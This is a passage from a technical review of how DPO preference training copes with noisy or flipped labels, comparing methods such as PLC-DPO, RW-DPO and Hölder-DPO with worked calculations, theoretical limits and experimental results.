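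Each state has its own loss. The clean loss is DPO's, the flipped loss is DPO's with the label reversed, and the tied loss is log(1 + e^|margin|), which pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO averages the three using the weights q, then mixes the result with plain DPO according to its confidence C:

C = ((largest q − 1/3) / (2/3))^κ

loss = (1 − γC) × DPO loss + γC × averaged loss

C is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight. The exponent κ controls how much an uncertain assignment counts, and γ rises after warm-up to a fixed maximum.

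The default preset, which Cho and colleagues call aggressive, sets τ_dir = 0.55, τ_tie = 1.15, κ = 0.8 and a maximum γ of 0.85. Their published settings leave out the initial preferences for the three states. If these are equal, a pair with z = −2 scores −3.64 for clean, 3.64 for flipped and −1.74 for tied. The flipped state gets a weight of 0.995, the tied state 0.005 and the clean state less than 0.001. C is 0.99, so at full strength about 84% of the final loss is on the reversed label and nearly all the rest is on the recorded one.

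The conservative preset gives the same pair a flipped weight of 0.97, but its maximum γ is 0.5, so only 45% of the final loss is on the reversed label. By the formula for the push, this preset can weaken the training signal from a pair with a negative margin but can't reverse it.

With equal initial preferences, the tied state also has little effect. Its weight peaks at one third when z = 0, but there C is zero and the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss. The pairs that look most like ties would therefore get no special treatment unless the initial preferences favoured ties.

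Subtracting the mean has a larger effect. The pair with a margin of 0.5 and z = −0.5 would get a flipped weight of 0.70, even though the policy ranks the two responses the same way as the label. An initial preference for the clean state would reduce this weight, but PLC-DPO evidently still treats many labels as suspect. In a run where Cho and colleagues had flipped 5% of the labels, the flipped state was the most probable one for 26% of pairs.

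*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates how much weight to give the recorded label and the reversed one. It has no option for ties, so it must treat a tied pair as evidence for one response or the other.

### One reliability weight per pair

RW-DPO uses a single weight w, the probability that the label passes on the true preference rather than its opposite. The probability of the recorded label is then

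P(label) = w × σ(margin) + (1 − w) × σ(−margin)

and the loss is its negative logarithm. With w = 1 this is plain DPO, and with w = 0 it is DPO with the label reversed. With w = ½ the probability is ½ whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect on training. This differs from giving equal weight to the two losses, as wDPO could, because that pushes the margin towards zero.

RW-DPO penalizes lowering a pair's weight w, because otherwise training could discount every pair that contradicts the policy. With u = −log w, the penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and constant after that. It rises fastest per unit of u when w first drops below 1, and stops rising once w reaches e^(−aλ), called the saturation weight.

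Two settings fix the penalty. The cut c is the number of spreads below zero at which down-weighting starts, and it gives λ = e^c − 1. The saturation weight w_sat gives a = −log(w_sat) / λ. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train with plain DPO for a while and set every weight to 1.
2. Standardise the margins and compute t = |2σ(z) − 1| for each pair.
3. If z is zero or positive, set w = 1. Otherwise, compute k = λ + log(w)/a from the current weight, or k = 0 if that is negative, and update w to k(1 + t) / (2t(1 + k)), but no higher than 1.
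4. Take training steps with these weights and the unstandardised margins, then return to step 2.

With c = 0.85, λ is 1.34. For a pair with z = −2, σ(z) is 0.119 and t is 0.762. The current weight is 1, so k = λ and the first update gives

w = (1.34 × 1.762) / (2 × 0.762 × 2.34) ≈ 0.66

A lower weight makes k smaller, so repeating step 3 lowers w again. In the language-model version, Luo and colleagues repeat this step on each batch until the weights settle. They use w_sat = 0.005, and the successive weights for this pair are 0.66, 0.64 and 0.64.

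A weight of 0.64 is a large correction, because a pair with a weight of ½ is already ignored. If the pair's unstandardised margin is −0.5, the push towards the recorded label falls from 0.62 to 0.14, less than a quarter of its original size. With these settings no pair's weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reverses a label in the language-model experiments.

Raising the saturation weight, w_sat, to 0.3 changes the outcome for the same pair. The weight falls from 0.66 to 0.54, 0.46, 0.37 and then 0.22. Because 0.22 is below w_sat, the next update sets the weight to exactly 0, which reverses the label. Luo and colleagues recommend settings like this when errors are likely to be on clear-cut pairs. Their theorems about recovering flipped labels don't cover the settings they used for the language model.

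### What a wrong flag costs

Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.5 that standardises to −2 in both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO. The methods treat it very differently:

| Treatment | Push towards the recorded label |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.62 |
| RW-DPO, c = 0.85, w_sat = 0.005 | +0.14 |
| Dropped | 0 |
| PLC-DPO, aggressive preset | −0.22 |
| Full reversal | −0.38 |

If the label was right, dropping the pair loses a good example, and reversing the label also adds a bad one. Down-weighting the pair loses part of its training signal, but the pair can still move the policy in the right direction, and its margin may recover.

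The best treatment on average depends on what share of the flagged labels are wrong. If 80% are wrong and the pairs resemble this one, keeping them pushes the model away from the true preference by an average of 0.37, while reversing them pushes it towards that preference by 0.23. If only 40% are wrong, keeping them pushes it 0.12 towards the true preference and reversing them pushes it 0.08 away. The break-even point is 50%, below which keeping the pairs is better than either reversing or dropping them. At most half of RW-DPO's flags on the language model were correct, so Luo and colleagues had good reason to avoid reversals there.

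This calculation covers only the average direction of training. Flagged pairs also have large gradients, and capping those may help even if most of their labels are right. In a revised version of their paper, which renames the method CompassDPO, Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on safety data. Capping alone improved the results more than label correction alone.

Cho and colleagues' ablation, in which they removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time, gives reversal more credit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback without adding any flips and measured win rates against plain DPO, which scores 50 by definition:

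| Version of PLC-DPO | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97 |
| Without the tied state | 57.56 |
| Without the running mean and variance | 57.52 |
| Down-weighting only | 53.42 |
| Without the flipped state | 51.62 |
| Without warm-up and confidence gate | 48.93 |

Down-weighting alone achieved less than half of the full method's average gain over DPO. However, that average covers four benchmarks that Cho and colleagues selected because the trend was clearest on them, and the results come from single runs. The gain also doesn't show that the original labels of the reversed pairs were wrong, because reversal holds down margins that plain DPO would push up, which may improve responses even when the original labels are correct.

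Cho and colleagues also ran ROPO on datasets they consider relatively clean, where dropping pairs should do the most harm. On Nectar-60k, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ROPO had an average win rate of 26.0% against plain DPO, compared with 50.0% for PLC-DPO. On ORPO-mix-40k, the figures were 48.9% and 50.9%. Because ROPO came close to matching DPO there, clean data alone doesn't explain its poor result on Nectar. ROPO's settings, which this rival team chose, may have contributed.

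When labels reflect genuine disagreement, dropping or reversing the minority labels exaggerates the majority's preference. If 70 of 100 labels on similar pairs favour one kind of response, the margin that fits them is log(70/30) = 0.85. Dropping half of the minority labels raises it to 1.54, and reversing that half instead raises it to 1.73.

### Self-confirmation

Using the policy's own margins to choose which labels to trust can entrench an early mistake. Suppose the first few hundred updates teach the policy to prefer long responses. Correct labels that favour a short response then get negative margins. Dropping these labels removes the examples that would have corrected the preference for length, and reversing them strengthens that preference. Co-teaching used two networks to reduce this kind of self-confirmation, but wDPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO each rely on one policy.

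Luo and colleagues show that the data alone can do little to prevent this. In their model, reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. A policy with exactly the wrong preferences therefore fits the data as well as the right one if the model treats every label as flipped. Only the penalty on low weights favours the solution that treats most labels as correct, and starting from a plain DPO fit keeps training near that solution.

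A bad start can still persist when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a true rule and a mistaken rule agree on most pairs, and annotators follow the mistaken rule wherever the two differ. Plain DPO then learns the mistaken rule and gives the flipped pairs positive margins. Luo and colleagues note that RW-DPO stays near such a solution if it starts there. If a few annotators had followed the true rule, their labels would have negative margins. *FA-DPO* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses patterned errors by estimating the probability of a flip from features of the pair, which works only if its model of how flips arise is right.

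The usual safeguards limit how much the policy's early margins can affect training. Warm-up delays correction, and PLC-DPO's confidence gate weakens it when no state clearly dominates. wDPO's budget limits the total correction in each batch. Cho and colleagues also treat the weights as constants when they compute gradients, so a single update can't reduce the loss by changing how much each label counts. Training can still reduce the loss this way over many updates, because every update changes the margins that set the next weights.

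In the ablation, removing both the warm-up and the gate lowered the average win rate from 58.97% to 48.93%, slightly below that of plain DPO. The safeguards therefore look essential, but this result doesn't show which of them matters. A separate test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that it may be the gate, since removing only the warm-up gave an average win rate of 57.9%, compared with 58.3% for the default settings. The model and benchmarks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

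Cho and colleagues tested for self-confirmation more directly by flipping 20% of the labels and extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, a longer warm-up should have made the flipped labels easier to find. The AUROC for detecting them barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, although the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. This is good evidence that the short warm-up did little harm in that setting. But random flips don't push the policy towards any particular mistaken rule, so the test provides little evidence about errors that do.

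## What theory says one label can reveal

Cho and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.73 for finding flipped labels during training, which means many of those labels go undetected. A better auditing model would find more of them, but there is a limit, because most datasets have only one label per pair and a single label is weak evidence about how it arose. Luo and colleagues worked out this limit for an auditor that knows people's preferences perfectly. A real auditing model has the further problem of learning from the same faulty labels.

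### If the auditor knew the true margin

The true margin d of a pair is the difference in hidden reward between its two responses under the Bradley-Terry model. In Luo and colleagues' account, a label arises in two steps. An annotator first picks the higher-reward response with probability σ(|d|) and the other response otherwise. The dataset then records that choice or, if the label is flipped, its opposite. So a label can contradict the true margin because it was flipped or because the annotator preferred the lower-reward response. If both happen, the label agrees with the true margin.

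An auditor who knows d can see only whether the label agrees with it. A flipped label contradicts the margin with probability σ(|d|) and a sound one with probability σ(−|d|). If flipped and sound labels are equally common, the best rule is to call every contradicting label flipped, and the chance of a mistake is

error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 0.27 for a margin of 1, 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 0.007 for a margin of 5. At a margin of 0 it is 0.5, so the label on a tied pair gives no information about whether it was flipped. No method can do better from one label unless it also has information about where flips tend to occur.

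If every pair in a dataset had a true margin of size 1, even a perfect auditing model would have an AUROC of only σ(1) = 0.73. This matches Cho and colleagues' figure by coincidence, since real margins vary, but it shows that a good model can score in this range.

Finding every flip is much harder than classifying one pair. Among 10,000 pairs with a margin of 5, the rule above makes about 67 mistakes. To bring the expected number below one, the margins must exceed about log(10,000) = 9.2. Luo and colleagues prove that exact recovery becomes near certain in large datasets if every margin is larger than log n by some fixed factor, where n is the number of pairs. They also prove that if flipped and sound labels are equally common and a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of recovering every flip tends to zero as n grows, whatever the method. With 1,000 pairs at a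 margin of 5, that chance is about 0.1%.

A margin of 9.2 means that about one honest annotator in 10,000 would choose the other response. Few comparisons of style or helpfulness are that one-sided. But an auditor who only wants a good list of suspect pairs can accept some mistakes, so the probability for each pair matters more to them.

### When flipped labels are a minority

Flipped labels are usually much rarer than sound ones, which makes a label that contradicts the margin less likely to be flipped. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a true margin of 1, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 73 of the 100 flipped labels and 242 of the 900 sound labels contradict the margin, so the probability that a contradicting label is flipped is 73/315, or 0.23. The other 27 flipped labels agree with the margin, so no margin audit can find them.

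For a share r of flipped labels and a margin of size d, Bayes' rule gives

P(flipped, given a contradiction) = r e^d / (r e^d + 1 − r)

| Share flipped | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 5 | Margin at which the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The last column, log((1 − r) / r), is the true margin above which a contradicting label is more likely to be flipped than honest. A pair exceeds that margin only if the flip rate r is higher than the share of annotators who honestly agree with the contradicting label. At a 10% flip rate, a pair on which 20% of annotators honestly dissent has a true margin of 1.4, and a contradicting label on it is flipped with probability 0.31. An auditor who reversed such labels would mostly overwrite honest minority answers.

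With a constant flip rate, the probability rises with d, so the best order ranks pairs by how strongly the true margin contradicts the label. This order can fail if annotators make more errors on close calls. Suppose the flip rate is 30% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 3. The table then gives probabilities of 0.54 and 0.29, so the pairs ranked lower are more likely to be flipped.

Labels from more annotators mainly help the auditor estimate d. If the auditor already knows d and flips are independent slips, a second annotator's label gives no evidence about whether the first annotator slipped. Asking the first annotator again would give some evidence. Labels from other people also help when the fault belongs to the pair itself, for example because the interface swapped the positions of the two responses for every annotator. Luo and colleagues' model assigns a reliability to each pair,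 and they note that one label can't determine that reliability if it may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

### What flipped labels do to the auditing model

A real auditor has to estimate d with a model trained on noisy labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the margin that DPO would learn with unlimited data and a model that can fit any set of margins. For a given pair of responses A and B, it has the same log-odds form as the margin for a divided group of raters:

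learned margin of A over B = log(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability that the recorded label favours A. If a share η of annotators honestly prefers A and labels flip at random with probability ε, then q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). Even when everyone prefers A, q is only 1 − ε, so the flips cap the size of the learned margin at log((1 − ε) / ε). The cap is 2.2 for 10% flips, 1.4 for 20% and 0.8 for 30%.

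At a 10% flip rate, the formulas give:

| True margin | Learned margin | Probability that a contradicting label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.9996 |

Random flips at a constant rate preserve the order of the pairs, so they don't by themselves spoil the ranking, but they do compress the margins. The cap on learned margins equals the break-even margin of the previous section, so an auditor who put learned margins straight into the formula for d would never find a label more likely flipped than sound. The true break-even margin of 2.2 corresponds to a learned margin of 1.52. All larger true margins correspond to learned margins between 1.52 and 2.20, where an estimation error of a few tenths can make a doubtful case look near-certain.

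The order of pairs by margin can change if some subjects have more flipped labels than others. A pair with a true margin of 3 in a subject where 30% of labels are flipped gets a learned margin of 0.76, slightly less than a pair with a true margin of 1 in a subject where 10% are flipped.

The formula also shows why the margin can't separate errors from disagreement. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels are flipped, q is 0.9, just as it is if 10% of annotators honestly prefer B and no labels are flipped. The learned margin and the loss on each contradicting label are the same in both cases. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), training DPO on conflicting preferences raised the margins of majority examples, while those of minority examples stayed negative and kept falling. The formula predicts this pattern for honest minorities, whose labels would look like flips to an auditor.

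For tied pairs, q is 0.5 and the learned margin should be zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found roughly this on Chinese-to-English translation data. Training on clear and tied pairs together barely raised the tied pairs' margins, and raised the clear pairs' margins much less than training on clear pairs alone did.

These results describe the end point of training, but most developers stop DPO early. Im and Li (2025) analyse a limited number of training steps in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They assume that the model represents prompts as two clusters, with one response correct for the first cluster and the other for the second. If the clusters are tight and well separated and there is enough data, the learned margin has the right sign on nearly all new pairs, even when the flip rate is not far below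 one half. The required gap between the flip rate and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N training pairs, so going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 makes it about 2.7 times smaller. Loosely clustered data need many more pairs.

This is encouraging for held-out audits on subjects with a clear right answer. But Im and Li also consider labels that vary because annotators are uncertain, and they get nearly the same guarantee after converting that uncertainty into an equivalent flip rate. Their theory therefore treats error and uncertainty as interchangeable in their effect on the model.

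### Why finite data breaks the cap

The cap of 2.2 depends on the model giving similar pairs similar margins. Suppose 10 of 100 near-identical pairs have flipped labels. If the model can't distinguish the pairs, it learns a margin of log(90/10) = 2.2 for the common preference, and the flipped labels get −2.2. If it can distinguish them, it can reduce the loss further by fitting each label separately. The recorded label on a flipped pair then has a probability of 1, and the margin that minimizes the loss is plus infinity.

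*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that when each pair has one label and no response appears in two pairs, the optimal policy for a flexible model gives every rejected response a probability of zero, including those an annotator meant to choose. Most preference datasets come close to meeting these conditions. A larger β makes training approach this optimum more slowly but doesn't change it, so an audit of the fully trained model would find no negative margins.

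*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses a simplified model of a single pair to describe how margins change during training. Without label noise, the margin keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. With a share ε of labels flipped, it settles at the same cap as in the formula above. The result with noise averages over which labels are flipped, as if the model saw a newly drawn label at every step, but in a real dataset a pair keeps the same label in every epoch. Once the model can treat the pair separately, the noise-free result applies, and the margin grows in the direction of the recorded label whether or not that label is right.

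Xu and colleagues' measurements fall between the two cases. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.1. The margin ended at about 104 without flips and at 11.4, 9.7 and 6.4 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. Flips clearly limited the margin, but the caps for those rates are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4, so the measured values were about four times as large. Xu and colleagues account for the gap with a fitted constant and attribute the gap to interactions between pairs that share parameters. The constant was about 4.4 for 500 training examples and 1.9 for the full dataset. Memorisation would produce the same trend, since a small dataset is easier to memorise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

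In practice, a model may memorise wrong labels slowly enough for an audit to find them first. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH for five epochs and found that, before overfitting, DPO rarely changed which response in a training pair was more likely. Of the pairs where the rejected response was more likely at the start, fewer than 10% had switched. But the margin measures only the change from the reference model, not raw likelihood, so it can turn positive much sooner. The audit can then stop flagging a pair with a flipped label even though the model's ranking of the two responses hasn't changed.

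### When an audit can recover the flips

Luo and colleagues also prove that their method, RW-DPO, which lowers the weight of contradicted pairs, finds nearly all flipped labels under certain conditions. The result holds even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, however large the dataset. Earlier theory for a similar method, R3M, required that share to shrink towards zero. The main assumptions are:

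- The true margin is a linear function of a fixed number of known features.
- The signal is strong. True margins grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, and few pairs lie close to the boundary between preferring one response and preferring the other.
- Each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. The flips may depend on the features.
- The initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction, with an error that vanishes in large datasets.
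- The cut, which sets how negative a margin must be before the method lowers a pair's weight, shrinks towards zero.

Under these assumptions, the estimated preference direction converges to the true one, and the share of flips the method misses and the share of sound labels it flags both tend to zero. For a given dataset, the theorem guarantees that the method treats pairs above a threshold correctly. The threshold includes the log n limit from the start of this section and a part that covers the error in the fitted direction and the size of the cut. The proof covers a fixed number of rounds of reweighting and retraining. Its bound on the direction error at least triples each round, so it gives no reason to expect more rounds to help.

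The assumption of a strong signal matters most for distinguishing errors from disagreement. When nearly all margins are well above log n, annotators almost never honestly prefer the lower-reward response, so nearly every label that contradicts the true margin is a flip. The theorem's conclusion depends on honest disagreement being this rare. Adding more pairs to a real dataset doesn't make people agree more, and at ordinary margins the probabilities in the earlier tables still apply.

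The requirement on the initial fit is also strict, because flips tied to a feature can violate it even when they are a minority. For random flips, Luo and colleagues expect plain DPO to meet it but don't prove this for finite samples.

The theorem also covers only the direction of preferences, not their scale. Pairs with large margins determine the direction, but only close calls carry information about the overall size of the margins, because those are the only pairs on which honest annotators often disagree. A flipped label on a close call looks exactly like honest disagreement, so flips there bias any estimate of the scale. An auditor may therefore have a sound ranking and still be unable to calculate the probability that a particular label is flipped.

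Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the settings they report fall outside the main theorems. The theorems require λ, the initial strength of the penalty on lowering a weight, to be at most the square of the saturation weight w_sat. With a cut of 1 and w_sat = 0.3, λ is 1.72 and the limit is 0.09. A further proposition removes this condition for a version of the method that repeats the weight update until the weights settle before retraining the model. The cut can then stay fixed if w_sat is high enough for the method to reverse labels fully. For a cut of 1, that means above 0.224, so 0.3 qualifies. This guarantee is weaker because it covers only flips that the model contradicts by at least about 1.87 robust spreads plus an allowance for the error in direction.

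The theory does not cover the language-model runs. They use a cut of 0.85, for which w_sat would have to exceed 0.173, but they set w_sat to 0.005. At that setting every flagged pair keeps a weight above one half, and Luo and colleagues expect at best a bias in the learned direction about as large as the flip rate. The theory also requires margins that are linear in a fixed set of features, and a language model's are not. The language-model results on flipped labels therefore rest only on experiments.

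### Wrong orderings from clean data

An auditing model can get preferences wrong even if no labels are flipped. As Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, a model with limited parameters can't express every reward function. If it can't express the true one, DPO picks the expressible one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. It may therefore get rare comparisons backwards in order to fit common ones well.

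The example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The learned margins are βθ for the first response over the third, −βθ for the second over the third and −2βθ for the second over the first. When θ is positive, the first margin has the correct sign and the other two have the wrong sign.

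Suppose that 90% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and 5% are of each other kind. With unlimited clean labels, minimising the DPO loss gives βθ = 0.60:

| Comparison | Share of data | True margin | Learned margin | Labels with a negative learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 90% | +1 | +0.60 | 27% |
| Second over first | 5% | +1 | −1.20 | 73% |
| Second over third | 5% | +2 | −0.60 | 88% |

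The lowest margins in this dataset belong to the labels that prefer the second response to the first. These labels are 3.7% of the data, and all of them are sound and agree with the majority. An auditor who dropped the lowest 3.7% would leave only labels that favour the first response on that comparison, and retraining would strengthen the mistake. More labels in the same proportions would not help. If the first comparison were less than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others, θ would turn negative. The model would then correctly prefer the second response to both others but wrongly put the third above the first, because no value of θ, its only adjustable number, orders all three correctly.

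A language model has billions of parameters and could easily fit three responses. The example matters more for held-out pairs, whose margins depend on how the model generalises from other comparisons, and for short training runs that adjust few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues tested a version of DPO with extra adjustable terms that let it fit rewards the policy can't express. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench 2, a separate set of preference pairs. Plain DPO lowered accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while their version raised it by 18%. This suggests that misspecification has practical effects. However, they measured accuracy by comparing raw likelihoods, so the result doesn't show how often margins have the wrong sign.

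An auditor can check for such errors by grouping held-out pairs by kind and counting the negative margins in each group. If more than half of a group's margins are negative, then, apart from chance variation, either the model orders that kind of pair wrongly or most of the labels are flipped. In the example, 73% and 88% of the margins are negative on the two rare comparisons. A person should read some of the pairs in such a group before anyone removes them.

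## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers test an audit by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, often between 10% and 40%, and recording which pairs they swapped. They then run the audit without this record and compare the pairs it flags with the pairs they swapped.

This design tests whether low margins identify labels that were flipped regardless of the pair's content. It provides weaker evidence about natural errors, which occur more often in close or misleading pairs, and about poisoned pairs, which can form a pattern that the model learns.

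Labels that the researchers didn't flip can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs were wrong from the start. Flipping 2,000 random pairs corrects about 200 of those errors and leaves about 800 among the 8,000 unflipped pairs, which the researchers treat as correctly labelled. Correctly flagging any of those 800 therefore counts as a false positive.

### Simulations with known margins

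Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true margin of every pair. Each pair had 10 or 50 numerical features, and the true margin was a weighted sum of them. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some, and tested how well each method recovered the weights.

In one set of simulations they flipped only clear-cut pairs, as if an annotator had clicked the wrong button on an easy question. At their main threshold, a true margin of 3.5, fewer than 3% of honest annotators would choose the lower-reward response. Flips made up 5% or 10% of the data, and these results average over both:

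| Method | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| RW-DPO | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.99 | 0.151 | 0.35 |

Trimming leaves out a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss, when fitting the model. It did as well as RW-DPO, so these simulations give no reason to prefer the more elaborate method for finding flips. But trimming needs a good guess of how many labels are wrong. The rates in the table imply that it dropped about 7.4% of the pairs when an average of 7.5% had flipped labels. It could match the flip rate because Luo and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs, which most auditors don't have.

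PLC-DPO found slightly more flips but flagged 15% of the sound pairs, perhaps because it subtracts the mean margin first.

The first two methods come close to the best possible result. The true margins had a standard deviation of 4. If they were normally distributed, an auditor who knew them exactly and flagged every label that contradicted a margin of 3.5 or more would catch 99% of the flips and flag 0.3% of the sound pairs. Honest annotators also contradict the true margin, but mostly when it is small.

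When Luo and colleagues chose which labels to flip from all pairs with a margin of at least 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate dropped to 0.70 and trimming's to 0.73. They also tried a version of RW-DPO that can fully reverse labels. At the 3.5 threshold, it reversed only 56% of the flipped labels, but 99% of its reversals were correct.

They give no detection rates for flips spread at random over all pairs, but they do report the angle between the learned and the true weights, which determines how well a model ranks responses. Under random flips, every method's average angle was within 0.01 radians of plain DPO's. The robust methods mostly improved the scale of the margins, so an auditor who only wants to rank pairs would gain little by replacing plain DPO with one of them.

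### Flips that follow a feature

In Luo and colleagues' simulations with flips tied to an irrelevant feature, a pair one standard deviation above the average on that feature was about seven times as likely to be flipped as an average pair. With symmetrically distributed features this did no more harm to the learned direction than random flips. With skewed features, the direction moved away from the true one:

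| Angle error (radians) | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.645 | 1.016 |
| Trimming | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.635 | 1.037 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.634 | 1.027 |
| RW-DPO | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.625 | 1.022 |
| Correct labels | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

With 10% or 20% of labels flipped, the correction methods recover a small part of the loss. At 40%, no method recovers the right direction, and none does better than plain DPO. If the features were spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs that a model orders wrongly would be the angle divided by π. A model with an angle of 1.02 radians would then order about 32% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% for a model trained on correct labels.

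At a 40% flip rate, the flips are concentrated enough that most labels are wrong where the irrelevant feature is high. The model learns the reversed preference there, so an audit would flag the remaining correct labels as errors.

### Hölder-DPO and sentiment labels

Real text is harder than a weighted sum of known features. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, tested detection on text whose true ranking they could compute. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the DPO loss with

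loss = −(1 + γ) × p^γ + γ × p^(1+γ), where p = σ(margin)

averaged over the pairs. With γ = 2, their default, this loss pushes a pair's margin upwards with a strength of 6p²(1 − p)². That is 0.375 at a margin of 0 and 0.012 at a margin of −3, where plain DPO pushes with a strength of 0.95. The influence of a flipped label fades towards zero as the model contradicts it more strongly. Statisticians call this property redescending, and Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four of its variants lack it.

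After training, they sort the pairs by p and flag the lowest. Since p rises with the margin, this is a margin audit whose auditing model was trained with a different loss. The number of flags comes from an estimate of how many labels are wrong:

estimated share = 1 − mean(p) × Σp^γ / Σp^(1+γ)

The estimate is exact if p is 1 for every correctly labelled pair and 0 for every flipped one. But it is above zero whenever p varies between pairs, even if every label is correct. Suppose a model gives half the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. Both values are above 0.5, so the model's preferences match every label, but with γ = 2 the formula gives an estimate of 7% wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues report an estimate of about 25% for the unaltered HH dataset, and some of that may come from variation in p.

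The main test used the first 20 tokens of film reviews as prompts. GPT2-large, an early language model, wrote four continuations of each, and a sentiment classifier scored them. In each pair of continuations, the one with the higher score became the chosen response. The training set had 10,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, with between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped. The estimated share of flipped labels was accurate when up to 20% were flipped and too low beyond that.

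They report the precision at 40% flips for several values of γ. Because the number of flags equals the estimated share times 10,000, we can work out the detection and false-flag rates too:

| γ | Estimated share flipped | Precision | Detection rate (derived) | False-flag rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
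| 6 | 41% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

At the default setting, the flags are very precise, but they miss nearly half of the flipped labels because the estimated share of flips is too low. Setting γ to 6 finds far more, but an auditor who didn't know the true flip rate couldn't tell that 6 was the better choice.

The task is also easy for the audit. Preference depends only on sentiment, and near-tied pairs have been removed. Every unflipped label matches the classifier, so there is no genuine disagreement for the audit to wrongly flag as error.

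Fujisawa and colleagues then flipped labels in Golden HH and described detection as nearly perfect with both a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Phi-2. GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses in that dataset, and an older, weaker model wrote the rejected ones. An auditing model can therefore find the flips by recognising which model wrote each response, which is much easier than judging which of two similar answers is better. For OASST1, where people wrote and rated the responses, the researchers report win rates but no detection figures.

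### A language model on UltraFeedback

The most informative test for an ordinary audit is Luo and colleagues' experiment with a language model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RW-DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, using random flips and three random seeds. A pair counts as flagged if its weight was below 1 in the second epoch:

| Labels flipped | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
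|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The audit misses about 70% of the flips, but its flags are between 1.7 and 2.4 times as precise as random ones, whose precision would equal the flip rate.

A simple model of the margins can explain these rates. It assumes that the margins of sound pairs follow a normal curve centred 0.36 robust spreads above zero, and that those of flipped pairs follow its mirror image, centred 0.36 below. RW-DPO's cut, at 0.85 spreads below zero, would then flag 11% of sound pairs and 31% of flipped ones, which matches the measured rates at 20% flips. The model also gives 64% of sound pairs a positive margin, close to the 63.4% preference accuracy that Luo and colleagues measured on separate pairs with clean labels.

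So the audit is about as accurate as the model's learned preferences allow. If a model orders only 63% of new pairs correctly, it also contradicts more than a third of the correct labels. The simulated models ordered pairs much more accurately. With clear-cut flips, RW-DPO's angle error was 0.092, which would put about 3% of pairs in the wrong order if the features were evenly spread.

Some of the gap also comes from where the flips fall. In the simulations above, every flip fell on a pair with an obvious answer. Random flips also fall on pairs where the two responses are nearly equal, and even an auditor who knew the true margins would miss many of those flips. Nobody knows the spread of true margins in UltraFeedback, so we can't tell how much a better model would improve the audit.

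Luo and colleagues report that a second epoch raised precision from 0.17–0.42 to 0.24–0.50. But they used a looser cut in the one-epoch runs (0.5 instead of 0.85), which by itself lowers precision. In the normal-curve model, the change of cut explains roughly half of the gain.

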